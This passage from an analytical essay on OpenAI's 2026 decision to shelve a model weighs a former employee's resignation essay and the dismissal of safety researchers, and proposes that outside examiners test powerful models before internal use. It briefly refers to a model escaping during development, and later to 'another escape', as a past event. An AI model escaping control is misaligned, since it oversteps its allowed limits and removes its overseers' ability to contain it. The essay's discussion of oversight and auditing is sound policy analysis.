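Some evidence supports the last reading. AI executives were to meet Trump the day after the announcement, and OpenAI was short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the shortage had led OpenAI to stop accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. But the decision also left OpenAI without a new product just before its annual developer conference. Some users promised to switch to Anthropic, and Jackson points to signs that talk of danger was worrying investors. A company seeking publicity would also have been more likely to announce the decision itself than to confirm a newspaper's report.

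A rough calculation helps to weigh the shelving against Robinson's essay. Suppose that either the tests can stop a launch that executives want, or the company overrides them unless a delay suits it. The chance that OpenAI would shelve a model like this one might be 60 per cent in the first case and 20 per cent in the second, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. The chance that an essay like Robinson's would appear might be 20 per cent in the first case and 40 per cent in the second, a ratio of 1 to 2. If both cases were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the tests can stop a launch are now 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. The essay does not shift the odds further because a company that is careless in other ways can still have tests that stop launches.

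Robinson's online critics said that people who leave AI companies should disclose how much stock they own and have sold. That would help, but it could make a former employee's criticism more credible than these critics expect, since someone who still holds shares loses money if the criticism hurts the company. Jan Leike made a similar complaint to Robinson's when he resigned as co-leader of an OpenAI safety team in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2025) reports. Similar complaints from two senior people who left more than two years apart are better evidence than one complaint, though Robinson surely knew what Leike had said.

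The day before the essay appeared, the Wall Street Journal reported that three other OpenAI safety researchers had left. The company said it had dismissed them for mishandling sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had left as OpenAI's chief futurist in July, replied that safety researchers should not be free to reveal technical secrets, but that the kind of information mattered and OpenAI had not said what kind it was. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, quotes both statements. Bot Mutiny found no reported link between these dismissals and Robinson's resignation. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak or a warning. An independent body where staff could take confidential information would be useful in either case, because it would protect those with a genuine warning and give leakers less of an excuse.

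### A provisional lesson from the autumn of 2026

Jackson thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should make it, because its competitors have strong incentives to be less careful. Governments already have some informal influence. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages and approved access one customer at a time, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). But approval at release would not have stopped a model from escaping during development, so a better lesson concerns what happens before release.

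| Part | Provisional lesson |
|---|---|
| Claim | If outside examiners test powerful models before companies put them to work internally, they will find serious problems that the companies' own tests missed. |
| Scope conditions | The models work for long periods with little supervision and could reach outside networks. |
| Probability | 75 per cent |
| What would overturn it | Examiners get full access to at least five such models and find nothing serious that the company had not already found. |
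| Review date | 30 September 2027 |

This lesson is useful under all three readings. If OpenAI's tests have real power, examiners can confirm it. If the culture is too hasty, examiners may catch what the staff missed, and if the company holds models back only when it is convenient, they can report that. There is little reason to wait, because a company can end the arrangement if it proves useless, while another escape could do lasting damage.

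The main drawback is delay, and a company that submits to examination alone may fall behind its rivals. OpenAI has made a similar complaint about its own pauses. In a post summarised in *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), it proposed that all leading developers show that their safeguards work before passing agreed limits, starting with how well people can monitor a model. It did not say where the first limit should be or how a company would qualify to pass it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, already divides its safeguards into those for research, internal use and public release, which would give examiners a place to begin. The auditors that six companies have promised to hire by 31 December could provide the first test of the lesson, but only if the companies let them examine models still in development.
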